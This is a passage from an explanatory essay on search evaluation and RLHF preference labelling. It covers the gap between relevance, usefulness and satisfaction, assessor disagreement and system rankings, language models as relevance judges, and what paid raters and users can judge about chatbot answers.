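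Another searcher's ratings are not always a good substitute for the original searcher's either. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, several students worked on each task, so two people with the same assignment sometimes rated the same page. Their usefulness ratings after the session, on a seven-point scale, differed by 1.5 points on average and matched exactly only 30% of the time. They agreed more closely about how easy a page was to understand.

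### Satisfied people who failed

In *How well does result relevance predict session satisfaction?* (2007), Scott Huffman and Michael Hochster, both at Google, found a "surprisingly strong" relationship between the relevance of search results and users' satisfaction with a session. According to *Predicting satisfaction with search* (2008), a blogger's summary of the paper, their simple measure combined the relevance of the first three results for the first query in a session. It treated navigational queries, where someone wants to reach a particular website, differently from the rest. Adding other properties of the query improved the prediction further.

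The studies measured different things, which may explain why this result seems to clash with Mao's 0.50 and even more with the 0.33. Huffman and Hochster predicted how satisfied people were with a whole session, while the 0.33 compares ratings of single pages. The type of task also matters. When someone types an airline's name to get to its home page, the first result is either that page or it isn't, so relevance, usefulness and satisfaction are unlikely to differ much. Jiang and colleagues note that their own tasks were more complex than such searches. It is reasonable to expect relevance to predict satisfaction well for quick lookups and less well for research that takes several steps.

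None of this shows that satisfied people succeeded. To test that, somebody other than the searcher has to check the result. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *"Satisfaction with Failure" or "Unsatisfied Success"*, did so for complex tasks. Searchers rated their satisfaction, and experts in the subject judged whether the search had succeeded. Matsumura (2018), a software engineer who presented the paper at a meetup, gives the results:

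- In 28.3% of cases the searcher was satisfied but had failed.
- In 12.0% the searcher was dissatisfied but had succeeded.

Satisfaction and success did not match 40.3% of the time. Cases where the user failed but was satisfied were more than twice as common as cases where the user succeeded but was dissatisfied.

The searchers' satisfaction agreed with the experts' verdicts in the remaining 59.7% of cases, which is not much better than chance. Kappa, the statistic that corrects agreement for chance, depends on how those cases divide between satisfied successes and dissatisfied failures. It is highest if they divide equally, and even then is only about 0.21. The contractors who labelled answers for InstructGPT agreed with one another considerably better than these searchers agreed with the experts.

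The exact percentages depend on how strictly the experts judged success. With a lower bar, some failures would count as successes, among both satisfied and dissatisfied searchers. Complex tasks also give people more chances to miss something without noticing, so the findings would differ for a simple search such as looking up a phone number. They still support Soergel's objection to using satisfaction as the measure of a search.

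Liu and colleagues looked for explanations in several factors, including how readable and credible the pages were, how difficult the task was, and what the searcher already knew. Readability is a plausible explanation because a clearly written page can leave someone feeling well informed even if it doesn't contain the answer.

### Better rankings that did not help

If relevance scores tracked usefulness closely, people should get more done with a search engine that scores better. Several researchers tested this directly around 2000, and their results cast doubt on the Cranfield tradition's reliance on such scores.

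In *Do batch and user evaluations give the same results?* (2000), William Hersh and colleagues used an ordinary test collection to find the ranking method that improved most on a baseline according to the assessors' marks. They then gave that method and the baseline to real users, who had to find as many different answers to a question as they could. The higher-scoring method gave the users no such advantage.

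In *Why batch and user evaluations do not give the same results* (2001), Andrew Turpin and Hersh took the queries that users had typed and checked the rankings each system returned. The better system had ranked relevant documents higher, which ruled out the explanation that the improvement never reached users because they type worse queries than the ones in test collections. Users did no better with the improved rankings, most likely because people on the weaker system found the relevant documents anyway, further down the list.

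In *User performance versus precision measures for simple search tasks* (2006), Turpin and Falk Scholer tried tasks much closer to what the scores measure. They built result lists to score between 55% and 95% on mean average precision, which rewards a system for placing relevant documents near the top and averages the result over many queries. In one task, people had to find a single relevant document as fast as possible, and better lists made no significant difference to the time they took. In the other, people had five minutes to find as many relevant documents as they could, and better lists helped, but only weakly.

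The experiments undermine the inference that a higher-scoring system helps people more, at least when both systems are decent. They don't show that ranking doesn't matter. The laboratory studies may have had too few participants to detect a small effect, and even the worst of these lists was quite good. A list in which nearly everything is irrelevant would surely slow people down.

People compensated for the weaker system by skipping results they didn't need, which they could do because they had a list. Someone who gets a single answer from a chatbot can ask again or look elsewhere, but has no other results to skip to, so we can't safely assume that users will compensate for a worse answer in the same way.

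### Labels from search logs

Search engines can't ask users to rate the usefulness of every page they visit, but they can record what users do. Mao and colleagues trained a model to estimate the students' usefulness ratings from behaviour alone, such as how long they stayed on a page and how much they scrolled. Its estimates correlated with the real ratings at 0.68. A model that used the page's content and what happened earlier in the search, but not the student's behaviour on the page, reached 0.45. The behavioural model had the advantage of eye-tracking data, which ordinary search engines don't have.

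Behaviour is ambiguous evidence, though. In the data from Jiang and colleagues, time spent on a page correlated with usefulness at 0.43 and with the effort the page had taken at 0.36. A long visit may mean that someone found a lot to read or that they struggled to find anything. The best cut-off for time on a page also depends on what the evaluator wants to predict. Mao and colleagues cite an online experiment by Jin Young Kim, Jaime Teevan and Nick Craswell, in which the best threshold was 38 seconds for predicting that an assessor would call a page relevant and 87 seconds for predicting that the user would call it helpful.

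In 2025 two groups gave such logs to language models. Dewan, Liu and Shah (2025), in *LLM-Driven Usefulness Labeling for IR Evaluation*, tested six models on two collections of recorded searches in which the searchers had rated the pages they clicked. The models received the query, each page's summary and rank, the time the searcher had spent on the page, and the searcher's own satisfaction ratings. For one collection, they also received relevance labels from outside assessors. The models then rated each page's usefulness from 0 to 3, without worked examples.

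On the collection with longer, task-based searches, the best correlation with the searchers' ratings was 0.38. On the other, which had shorter searches, it reached 0.48 in a query-by-query analysis. These figures are modest, considering that the prompt included the searcher's satisfaction. Removing the satisfaction and behaviour data but keeping the relevance labels lowered the correlation only slightly, from about 0.37 to 0.33 for the larger of two models tested this way, so much of the information the models used to judge usefulness was available from relevance.

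Dewan and colleagues also tested whether the models could recognize pages whose relevance and usefulness differ. They split the pages into four groups, by high or low relevance and high or low usefulness, and found correlations from −0.13 to 0.19 within the groups. They took this as a sign that the models have trouble telling relevance and usefulness apart. But splitting the pages this way lowers the correlations for any labeller, because the pages within each group vary little in usefulness. A better test would count how often a model gave a high usefulness score to a relevant page that the searcher had found useless.

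Wang, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs to Evaluate Usefulness of Document*, improved on the same idea by changing how they questioned the model. Their method, CLUE, shows the model all the pages a person clicked for one query and asks which, if any, were very useful. It sets those aside and asks which of the others were fairly useful, then which were somewhat useful, and gives the lowest grade to the rest. The model answers each question several times, and CLUE takes the majority answer. The instructions draw on users' accounts of how they judge pages. Wang and colleagues report that these labels matched searchers' own ratings better than labels from human outsiders did, and improved predictions of satisfaction.

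A language model with a record of the search can guess what helped the searcher more accurately than a human assessor. Some of the models in these experiments were already small or old in 2025, and newer ones may well do better, but they can only use what the record contains. CLUE's prompt includes the searcher's background and goal as well as the clicks and reading times, because the dataset provided them. An ordinary search log doesn't include the searcher's background or goal.

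## How much do search assessors disagree, and does it change the result?

Outside assessors disagree with searchers and with one another. In a TREC evaluation, one assessor usually judges all the documents for a topic, so which search engine wins might depend on who did the judging. If so, the scores would be much less useful, even though any team can reproduce them.

Ellen Voorhees, who defended the Cranfield method in a 2009 talk, had tested a decade earlier whether disagreement among assessors changes the result. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000), which extended a 1998 conference paper, is still the usual response to the objection that relevance is subjective.

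### Three assessors per topic

The study used topics from TREC-4. For each topic, the person who wrote it judged the documents first. Two other TREC assessors then judged a sample of those documents, with up to 200 that the topic's writer had marked relevant and up to 200 marked irrelevant. According to NIST, 14 assessors took part.

Voorhees measured agreement by overlap:

overlap = documents that both assessors call relevant / documents that at least one of them calls relevant.

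Suppose two assessors each mark ten documents as relevant, with six in common. Together they have marked 14 different documents, so the overlap is 6/14, or 0.43. Documents that both reject don't count, because most documents are plainly off the subject and including them would make agreement look high.

*Overview of EIREX 2010* (2012), which repeated Voorhees's analysis with student assessors, reports that her overlaps ranged from 0.30 to 0.49 and that the students averaged 0.42. Voorhees also treated one assessor's relevant documents as if a search engine had returned them and scored them against another assessor's marks. Precision ranged from 0.61 to 0.82, and recall from 0.53 to 0.70. An engine that returned exactly what one assessor wanted would therefore still get a mediocre score from another. A slide on NIST's website, *What is going on here?*, puts the resulting ceiling for search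 engines at about 65% precision at 65% recall.

Even these overlaps are too high for the full set of documents. Voorhees's sample contained about 91% of the documents that the topic's author had called relevant but only 14% of the others, so it left out many that the author had rejected but another assessor would have accepted. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) corrects for this and estimates that the topic author's overlap falls from 0.42 to 0.30 with the first of the other assessors and from 0.49 to 0.35 with the second. The same estimates imply that the author and the first assessor gave the same verdict on 91% of documents, but their kappa is only about 0.44, almost the same as for InstructGPT's contractors.

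### The rankings barely moved

With three assessors for each of 48 topics, there are 3^48 ways to choose one assessor per topic, and each choice gives a complete set of judgments. Voorhees sampled from these sets, ranked the TREC-4 systems under each one, and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs of systems in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Ten systems make 45 pairs, so if two adjacent systems swap places, tau is (44 − 1)/45, or 0.96.

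NIST gives the mean tau as 0.938. The 33 TREC-4 systems that searched the full collection make 528 pairs, so a tau of 0.938 means about 16 pairs changed order. Voorhees found similar results with other queries, measures and groups of assessors, and when combining several assessors' opinions. One later summary lists 0.89, which would still mean only about one pair in 18 changed order. Researchers have since adopted Voorhees's suggestion that two rankings with a tau of at least 0.9 are effectively equivalent.

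So people who disagreed about half or more of the relevant documents still agreed about which search engines were better.

### Why the order survives

Suppose systems X and Y each return three documents for each of four queries. Ruth and Tom judge all 24 documents and disagree about exactly one in each list of three, or a third of the total. The table shows how many documents in each list Ruth and Tom each call relevant.

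| Query | X, judged by Ruth | X, judged by Tom | Y, judged by Ruth | Y, judged by Tom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Average precision over the four queries | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The two assessors would pick different winners on queries 2 and 4. But Tom's disagreements help X on one of those queries and hurt it on the other, and both assessors rank X first overall. Their overlap is 0.53, slightly above the highest in Voorhees's study.

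Now suppose Tom is inclined to accept long documents and reject short ones, and that Y returns mostly long documents while X returns mostly short ones. He still disagrees with Ruth about one document in each list, but now always in Y's favour. His score for X falls to 0.33 and his score for Y rises to 0.83, which reverses their order, even though his overlap with Ruth is slightly higher than before, at 0.56. An evaluator therefore can't judge whether a ranking is safe from the amount of disagreement, and needs to know whether the disagreement is related to the systems being compared.

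Suppose changing the assessor typically moves the gap between two systems on one query by *s*. If these movements are unrelated to the systems and to one another, the gap averaged over *n* queries typically moves by only *s*/√*n*. With *s* = 0.3 and 48 queries, that is about 0.04. A true gap of 0.10 would then change sign about one time in a hundred, and a gap of 0.02 about one time in three. If the assessor also consistently favours one system by *b*, the average moves by *b* as well, however many queries there are.

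*Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* uses a simulation to separate these two cases. Its first method flipped the original judgments at random, at the rates seen between real assessors, regardless of where the systems had ranked a document. This imitated a second assessor poorly, since it cut the systems' scores to half or less of their real values, but it cut them all by similar amounts, and tau stayed at 0.91 to 0.92. The second method made flips depend on how highly the systems as a group had ranked each document. The scores were much closer to the real ones, but tau fell to about 0.86. High-ranked documents were more likely to be marked relevant, so the method favoured systems that returned the same documents as the others.

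Assessor disagreement also affects the results more when there are fewer queries. *Overview of the TREC 2022 NeuCLIR Track* (2023) reports that a second assessor re-judged only 28 topic-language pairs. Tau was sometimes as low as about 0.62 for measures such as mean average precision, and about 0.50 for recall. The organizers attribute part of the low values to the small number of topics.

### When the choice of assessor matters

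Voorhees's assessors were mostly alike. They worked for the same organization, and they had similar training. Soboroff, Bailey and colleagues, in *Relevance assessment*, a paper of 2008, asked whether less similar judges are interchangeable. They distinguished three kinds:

- Gold judges had created the topics and were experts in the task.
- Silver judges were experts in the task but had not created the topics.
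- Bronze judges were neither.

Agreement between the gold, silver and bronze judges was low. Gold and silver judges still ranked the systems similarly, while bronze judges' rankings differed slightly but consistently from the gold judges'. Expertise seems to have mattered more for the ranking than having written the topic. Only 33 topics had gold judgments, too few to establish the size of the effect. But a contractor who labels answers to a customer's prompt is usually in the same position as a bronze judge.

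Assessors can also err in a consistent direction. *The Effect of Assessor Errors on IR System Evaluation* (Carterette and Soboroff, 2010) simulated several types of bad assessor, including lazy and pessimistic ones, for the TREC Million Query track, which used many more topics than usual and far fewer judgments for each. Average scores remained reliable, but systematic errors could have a large effect on the ranking of systems. "Liberal" assessors, who judge too many documents relevant, disrupted the ranking, while "conservative" ones, who judge too few relevant, left it stable.

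This is probably because relevant documents are rare. The TREC-4 topic authors judged about 82 in every 1,000 documents relevant. If a conservative assessor accepts only half of those, all 41 accepted documents are still relevant. If a liberal assessor accepts all 82 and also a tenth of the other 918, about 92 of the 174 accepted documents are irrelevant. Systems that return these irrelevant documents then get much of the credit, and adding topics doesn't help if the same kind of assessor judges them all.

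### Close contests between strong systems

*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) repeats Voorhees's experiment on a 2019 collection that developers of modern search systems use heavily. The collection has 43 queries from Bing's search logs, short passages instead of full documents, and four grades of relevance. Unlike the older topics, the queries come with no description of what the searcher wanted. Eight academics who work on search re-judged the passages, with two of them assigned to each query.

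With so little information, two judges imagined different searchers. For "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy", one pictured a person worried about a sibling's future. The other pictured someone with medical training who needed only the link between the two conditions, and rejected nearly everything. Another query, "dog day afternoon meaning", could refer to a phrase or a film. Kappa for three judges, the original and two new ones, was between 0.17 and 0.28 on the four grades, and between 0.31 and 0.44 when the researchers reduced the grades to relevant or not.

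The ranking of systems under the new judgments was still close to the original, with a tau of 0.88. But the systems that moved most were built on large language models or trained to imitate them. Random disagreement should mainly reorder systems with nearly equal scores. Parry and colleagues found that some pairs with large gaps in score also changed order often, and that these pairs typically consisted of a ranker based on a large language model and another kind of neural ranker. That looks more like Tom's liking for long documents than like random disagreement.

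They also scored the new human judges as though they were search engines. On a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards ranking the best passages near the top, their pooled judgments scored 0.81 against the original labels, while the best systems scored 0.78 to 0.80. Scores on the collection no longer separated the leading systems from people who had read the passages carefully. A system that scored well above 0.81 would probably have learned the original assessors' particular readings of the queries. This becomes more likely after years of development against one set of labels, because developers keep the changes that raise the score.

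### Treating a judgment as a forecast

One could also stop treating an assessor's judgment as the truth with some noise added. Demeester, Aly and colleagues (2015), in *Predicting Relevance based on Assessor Disagreement*, treat it as evidence about what other people would think. For each grade *i*, their model has a parameter

p(R | i) = the probability that a random user would find a result relevant, given that one assessor gave it grade *i*.

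An evaluator estimates these probabilities from a limited set of documents that two assessors have judged, then applies them to documents with a single judgment. In TREC-4, for example, when the topic's author called a document relevant, the first of the other assessors agreed about 51% of the time. When the author called a document irrelevant, that assessor called it relevant about 5% of the time. If the author marked six of the ten results on a page relevant, the page would ordinarily count as having six relevant results. Under the model, another person could expect to find about 3.3 (6 × 0.51 + 4 × 0.05).

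This figure better reflects what one judgment can support, and evaluators can calculate it from the disagreement between assessors. Its weakness, which Demeester and colleagues acknowledge, is that the "random user" is really another assessor, since the evaluator has only assessors' judgments. The model describes users only if assessors can put themselves in a user's position, at least on average, and assessors hired to judge other people's topics are less certain in their judgments.

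Changing the question can also reduce disagreement. Demeester and colleagues cite work by Ben Carterette and others in which people agreed more when choosing the better of two results than when grading results one at a time. Preference labels for chatbots also use paired choices.

### Language models as assessors

Voorhees's result matters more now that evaluators want to replace human assessors with language models. If replacing one person with another hardly changes the ranking, perhaps replacing a person with a model doesn't either.

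Paul Thomas and colleagues are among those who have argued for using language models as assessors. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that models' judgments correlate strongly with those of trained assessors and are generally better than crowd workers', and that system rankings based on model and human judgments have taus of 0.8 and higher. *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026) says that in some studies, models given detailed instructions have matched and sometimes exceeded human accuracy. But at a tau of 0.8, a tenth of all system pairs still change order, about three times as many as in Voorhees's study.

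More recent figures are higher. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) compared an automatic judge with reference judgments on two Brazilian collections. Tau was between 0.90 and 0.93, which meets Voorhees's threshold, and most disagreements were between neighbouring grades. One of the collections comes from *NormasTCU* (2026), which tested several combinations of model and prompt because earlier work had shown that both affect the judgments.

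Ian Soboroff argued the other side in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024). Voorhees's 1998 paper had made him wonder how random the judgments could become before the ranking of systems changed. In an experiment published in 2001, Soboroff and others labelled documents as relevant at random. The ranking correlated moderately with the official one, but the best systems came out as average or poor. Documents that many systems had returned were the most likely to be labelled relevant, so systems scored well if they returned the same documents as the others. The best systems got little credit for finding relevant documents that the rest had missed.

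Soboroff's objection to language models follows the same reasoning. When a model's output is treated as the truth, a system's score measures how similar the system is to that model. This matters most when the system under test is built on a language model. *Judging with Personality and Confidence* cites a report by Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz that model judgments may favour such systems. Model judges may also be too generous, a problem that *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) examines. A judge that accepts too much resembles the liberal assessors who disrupted rankings in the earlier simulations.

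High taus don't resolve these objections, because tau gives every pair of systems the same weight. A judge can separate the good systems from the bad, reach a tau above 0.9, and still rank the wrong system first. Critics also say that models distinguish grades of relevance less finely than people do, though better models may well overcome that. Favouritism towards similar systems is harder to rule out by improving the judge, because the systems being tested improve with the same models. A more convincing test would compare human and model judgments on only the strongest systems, including some that use a language model and some that don't.

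For now, model judges are reasonable for ranking a varied set of systems, but risky for deciding between two leading systems that use the same model as the judge.

### What is stable

The stability result applies to ranking fixed systems by their average scores. In Voorhees's study, 33 systems had already produced their results, and each received a mean score over 48 topics. Replacing some trained assessors with others left about 97% of the pairs of systems in the same order. Assessors still disagreed as much about individual labels, and the winner on any single topic could still depend on who judged it. The systems also couldn't adapt to the judgments, whereas a reward model learns from the labels, so the result doesn't automatically apply to training.

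## What are preference raters asked to judge, and on whose behalf?

The contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT did much the same job as search assessors, judging texts on behalf of people they had never met. Other preference labels come from crowdworkers who make up a question and judge the replies, or from ordinary users who wanted the answer. A reward model can learn from all of these labels in the same way, although the raters knew different things and followed different instructions.

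### Whose question it is

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained a model to summarize posts from the discussion site Reddit. In one post, a 20-year-old man said he was cycling to the beach the next day for his first ever date and asked for tips. Raters compared short summaries of posts like this. They hadn't written the posts and didn't need summaries of them. The researchers wanted summaries that were good by their own judgment but couldn't make enough comparisons themselves, so they hired raters to judge on their behalf.

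In an earlier project, raters had approved of summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore trained their raters on a shared set of examples, told them which summaries the researchers had chosen and why, and kept only raters who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. This should make the labels a better measure of what the researchers meant by a good summary, though it doesn't show what Reddit's readers would want.

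InstructGPT's contractors judged responses on customers' behalf and skipped prompts whose purpose was very unclear. They often had little information about what a customer wanted. Half of the questions that came without an accompanying text were at most 18 tokens (about 14 words) long. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a customer's intention could differ from what a contractor inferred from the prompt alone.

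Both datasets are old now, but paid raters still judge answers to strangers' prompts. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 40,000 comparisons that the chip company NVIDIA released along with its instructions to raters. Over 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions judged answers to prompts that other people had sent to ChatGPT. Those who judged scientific questions needed a relevant degree, and those who judged code needed experience as software engineers. NVIDIA's previous dataset, *HelpSteer2* (2024), used about 1,000 raters in the US.

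The HelpSteer3 raters saw much more of each conversation, about 2,600 characters on average. But NVIDIA had replaced ChatGPT's earlier replies with replies from other models, so the user's later messages responded to answers that the raters never saw. If a user wrote "no, shorter", the raters couldn't tell how long the rejected answer had been. NVIDIA's researchers checked about a hundred of these conversations and found few that seemed unnatural, though a conversation can seem natural even when raters can't see what the user was reacting to.

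Anthropic had crowdworkers write their own prompts, so they didn't have to guess what a stranger meant. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), the workers chatted with a model that offered two replies at each turn. They chose one and continued the conversation from there. However, they didn't necessarily need the answers to their prompts. For example, Anthropic suggested that its regular workers ask for a Reddit post in the style of *The New York Times* or, as a test of honesty, ask why machine screws are important when cooking pasta.

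Visitors to Arena write their own prompts too, some because they want the answer and others because they want to see which model can solve a riddle. People who press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button in a product are more likely to have a real need. Some products then ask for more detail. In software from Contextual AI, which sells AI agents to businesses, a thumbs-down opens a form where the user can select reasons and add a comment.

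### What "better" means on the form

Stiennon and colleagues gave raters six qualities to consider: capturing the essence of the post, clarity, accuracy, serving the same purpose as the post, brevity, and matching the post's style. They asked raters to give more weight to the qualities earlier in the list.

Ouyang and colleagues used different priorities for training and evaluation. When contractors labelled the training data, they put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, the researchers reversed the order for most tasks because they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness. The labels used to train InstructGPT and the labels used to evaluate it therefore measured slightly different constructs. In borderline cases during the evaluations, contractors had to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.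 This is a sensible tie-breaker, but the resulting label reflects the contractor's taste rather than the customer's need.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic mostly left the meaning of "helpful" to their crowdworkers' intuition. They hoped that a large and varied set of labels would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked one. They did give some guidance, for example that lying isn't helpful and that the model should help as a friend or an expert would.

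NVIDIA's instructions for HelpSteer3 are far more specific. Raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 on correctness, clarity, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness, then chose between the two answers mainly by helpfulness. The top score was for an answer "completely aligned with the spirit of what the prompt was asking for". Raters had to weigh mistakes by how much they mattered to the request. If someone asks who won the 2024 European football championship, an answer that names Spain but gets the date and city wrong is better than one that names England and gets everything else right.

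Raters are mostly asked about usefulness, but the reasons that HelpSteer3 raters wrote for their choices are mostly about the text. Wang and colleagues searched these reasons for keywords and found words such as "helpful" and "useful" in 16.5% of them, words about correctness in 49.4%, and words about clarity or format in 49.5%. Keyword counts miss reasons that make the same point in other words, and raters had only a sentence or two to explain their choices. But the pattern makes sense, since a rater can judge correctness and clarity without knowing the person who asked. In a similar analysis in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), only 5.9% of written reasons mentioned style, though raters may not notice or admit everything that sways them.

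### What raters check and how long they take

Raters of summaries could check accuracy against the full post, which was on the screen. Stiennon and colleagues had raters write down what they took each summary to mean before they read the post, because someone who has already read it will fill the gaps in a vague summary without noticing. When they wrote these interpretations, raters knew only what a reader of the summary alone would know. None of the other datasets here matched raters' knowledge to the user's so directly.

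Facts about the world are harder to check. Anthropic told its crowdworkers to check specific claims but didn't expect them to do much checking. Bai and colleagues report that workers often preferred replies with broken web links, even though clicking the links would have shown that they didn't work. Pay may have contributed, because workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who supplied about 80% of the data, were paid per task rather than per hour, which encouraged quick conversations.

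NVIDIA let raters use a search engine, banned them from using AI tools, and required them to explain each answer's helpfulness score in 50 to 250 words. These rules make careless rating harder. Raters also had to skip prompts that asked for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. This is prudent, since a rater without the right training might reward dangerous advice, but it leaves the dataset with few or no labels for the questions where a pleasant but wrong answer could do the most harm.

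Outsiders can rarely find out how long raters spent on each pair. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that available datasets usually leave out time on task, breaks and workload. They suspect that stressful conditions could push many raters' choices in the same direction, in which case collecting more labels would not cancel the error. They propose a way to test this but have not yet shown that it happens.

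The table puts these conditions side by side.

| Labels | Who judges | Whose need | What they can check | Pace | When they judge | What they choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries (2020) | Paid raters trained to agree with the researchers | No actual reader's | The summary against the full post | Hourly pay, with a minimum speed | After reading the summaries, then the post | The better summary |
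| InstructGPT (2022) | About 40 contractors | Mostly a customer's | The answers against the prompt | An on-screen timer | After reading four to nine answers | The most helpful answer in training, but usually truthfulness and harmlessness first in evaluation |
| Anthropic's helpfulness data (2022) | Crowdworkers | Their own, often invented | Facts, though Anthropic expected little checking | Mostly pay per task | At each turn, before continuing | The more helpful and honest reply |
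| HelpSteer3 (2025) | Over 6,400 paid raters, some of them specialists | A stranger's | Facts, with a search engine | Slowed by written explanations | Long after the user asked | The better answer, mainly by helpfulness |
| Arena votes | Any visitor | Their own, real or invented | Whatever they care to look up | As they like | After reading both answers | The better answer |
| Thumbs buttons | The product's users | Their own | The answer against their own situation | Usually one click | Usually soon after reading | Good or bad, sometimes with reasons |

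### Which search concept each label resembles

Like an outside assessor of search results, a paid rater who judges answers to a stranger's prompt can be much surer about whether an answer is on topic, accurate and clear than about whether it helps the user. *When does Relevance Mean Usefulness and User Satisfaction in Web Search?* reports that outside assessors can judge usefulness if they get more context about the search. A paid rater, however, usually knows nothing about the user beyond the conversation. Labels from InstructGPT and HelpSteer3 are therefore probably best read as judgments of topical relevance, accuracy and clarity, plus a guess about usefulness.

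The Reddit summary judgments are the closest to Cranfield's, because anyone who has the post and the summary can judge whether the summary represents the post, even years later. This is different from judging whether the summary would help a particular reader, and the raters had no particular reader in mind.

When users vote on answers to their own questions, they report satisfaction. If the traveller gives the breezy answer a thumbs-up before going to bed, the product records her relief. She could change her vote after she pays $100 at the airport several hours later, but few people would think to return to an old chat.

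Her satisfaction still reflects things an outsider doesn't know. She would probably give a thumbs-down to the vague answer, which listed several possible limits and sent her back to the airline, because it didn't settle her question. A rater who knew nothing about her trip might find the same answer accurate and suitably careful. In that case, her vote would be the better guide to usefulness.

Users' feedback is also scarce. *Feedback by Design* (2026) identifies four barriers to good feedback in conversations with chatbots: common ground, verifiability, communication and informativeness. The researchers compared ChatGPT with FeedbackGPT, a version they designed to lower these barriers. People gave more feedback with FeedbackGPT, and their feedback was more relevant and specific. A better interface can therefore help developers understand why the traveller liked an answer, but she still can't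 report that the answer was wrong until she finds out.

Crowdworkers who invent a prompt resemble the subjects in Borlund's simulated tasks, who are given a short story about why they need the information they search for. Both groups can judge the result against a need they understand. But the crowdworkers write the story themselves, can change it as they go, and lose nothing if the answer is wrong. Someone who really had a new dog and a nervous cat would open a link to advice because they wanted to read it, and would find out if the link was dead.

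### Where the comparison fits badly

Judging usefulness takes knowledge of the user's situation and of whether the answer is correct, and paid raters sometimes know more than users about the second. The traveller knows her ticket and her suitcase but not the weight limit. If her prompt names the airline, a paid rater with a search engine can look up the limit, see that the breezy answer is wrong and prefer the blunt one. On factual questions with a detailed prompt, a paid rater's label may measure usefulness better than the user's own.

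People also often want a text for its own sake, but the three search concepts assume they want it in order to do something else. About 46% of the prompts used for InstructGPT's reward model asked for a piece of writing, such as a story, and only 15% were questions to answer. If a woman asks for a silly poem about her cat and laughs at it, she is satisfied, the poem was useful and the task succeeded, with no later result to check. Even a careful rater is a poor substitute for her if they don't share her sense of humour.

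A user's satisfaction with a poem shows that it succeeded only if she is its audience. A poem for a colleague's retirement party succeeds if the colleague enjoys it, and the person who asked for it may misjudge that. A cover letter succeeds if it gets an interview. The user's satisfaction with these texts is a prediction of whether they will succeed, and an experienced recruiter might judge the letter better than the applicant does.

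Labels about harm have no close counterpart among the search concepts, because relevance, usefulness and satisfaction all concern the person who asked. Anthropic collected about 118,000 comparisons of helpfulness and about 44,000 of harmfulness, in which crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour and then chose the *more harmful* reply. A malicious user might have wanted that reply. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI at first had contractors mark outputs as potentially harmful, but stopped because this required too much speculation about how people would use them. They asked narrower questions instead, such as whether an answer contained violent content. They still asked raters to judge helpfulness, although that also requires speculation about what people will do with an answer.

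### Can an outsider predict what the user will think?

Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, tested this with people who had real questions. They built a tool that infers a profile of the user's interests from a few papers, suggests ways to tailor a research report to that profile, such as adding a section on a certain topic, and then writes the report.

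The tool did well when language models judged its output for simulated users. Then 21 computer science researchers each spent 90 minutes with it, bringing five papers and three questions of their own. They were satisfied with 73% of what they judged, which included statements in their profiles, suggested changes and parts of the reports. Their other judgments revealed nine common faults that the automatic tests had missed. For example, some suggested changes were too narrow, and some reports were too general for people who knew the field.

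Balepur and colleagues then tested whether language models could predict these reactions. For every output that a user disliked, they added two that the same user had liked, one chosen at random and one as similar as possible in style. Four models had to predict whether the user would be satisfied, given the same context as the user, a definition of the fault in question, and six worked examples. Someone who always guessed "satisfied" would be right about two-thirds of the time, and none of the models did significantly better.

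This is a harsh test, partly because the liked and disliked outputs were so similar, and partly because overall accuracy can hide some skill. Suppose a judge sees 30 disliked outputs and 60 liked ones, and flags 18 of the disliked ones and 21 of the liked ones as disliked. It is right 63% of the time, while always guessing "satisfied" would be right 67% of the time. Yet 46% of the outputs it flags were disliked, compared with 33% of all outputs, so a developer could learn something from its flags. With only 21 users, the study could also have missed a small advantage. Balepur and colleagues think that other prompts, or a reward model trained on more of this feedback, might do better, and so might newer models.

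The study also didn't test human raters as judges, so the result doesn't apply directly to them. Many of the judgments were about whether a profile described the user correctly, which is harder for an outsider to judge than an answer to a factual question. But the models had the user's chosen papers, while a rater working on InstructGPT or HelpSteer3 had only the prompt and perhaps some earlier conversation. With so much less information, raters probably can't easily predict what a particular person will like.

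Another way to do without users is to have a language model play the user and rate its own satisfaction. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) found that such simulated users rate far too generously. On a scale from 0 to 2 for practical utility, they gave the top score 99.7% of the time, compared with 59% for conversations with human users. Because the simulated ratings barely vary, a developer could learn almost nothing from them.

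Most researchers who work on personalized systems test them without users. Balepur and colleagues looked at 31 papers on personalization from a leading 2025 conference on language technology and found that only two studied real end users. User studies also have limits. One participant called the research tool a potential "great timesaver", but nobody had yet measured whether it saved time. Balepur and colleagues say that people find such benefits hard to predict, and suggest following users for longer and recording the time they take and the citations they open.

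## Which features of an answer win preference labels?

Raters' written reasons reveal only part of what they judge, because people can't report everything that sways them. Their choices provide further evidence. A single choice of the warm reply to the panicking speaker can't show why it won, because that reply is longer, kinder and more specific than the blunt one. But over thousands of pairs, these features occur in different combinations, such as long answers that are cold or short ones that are specific. A researcher can therefore describe how the two answers in each pair differ and calculate which differences predict the winner.

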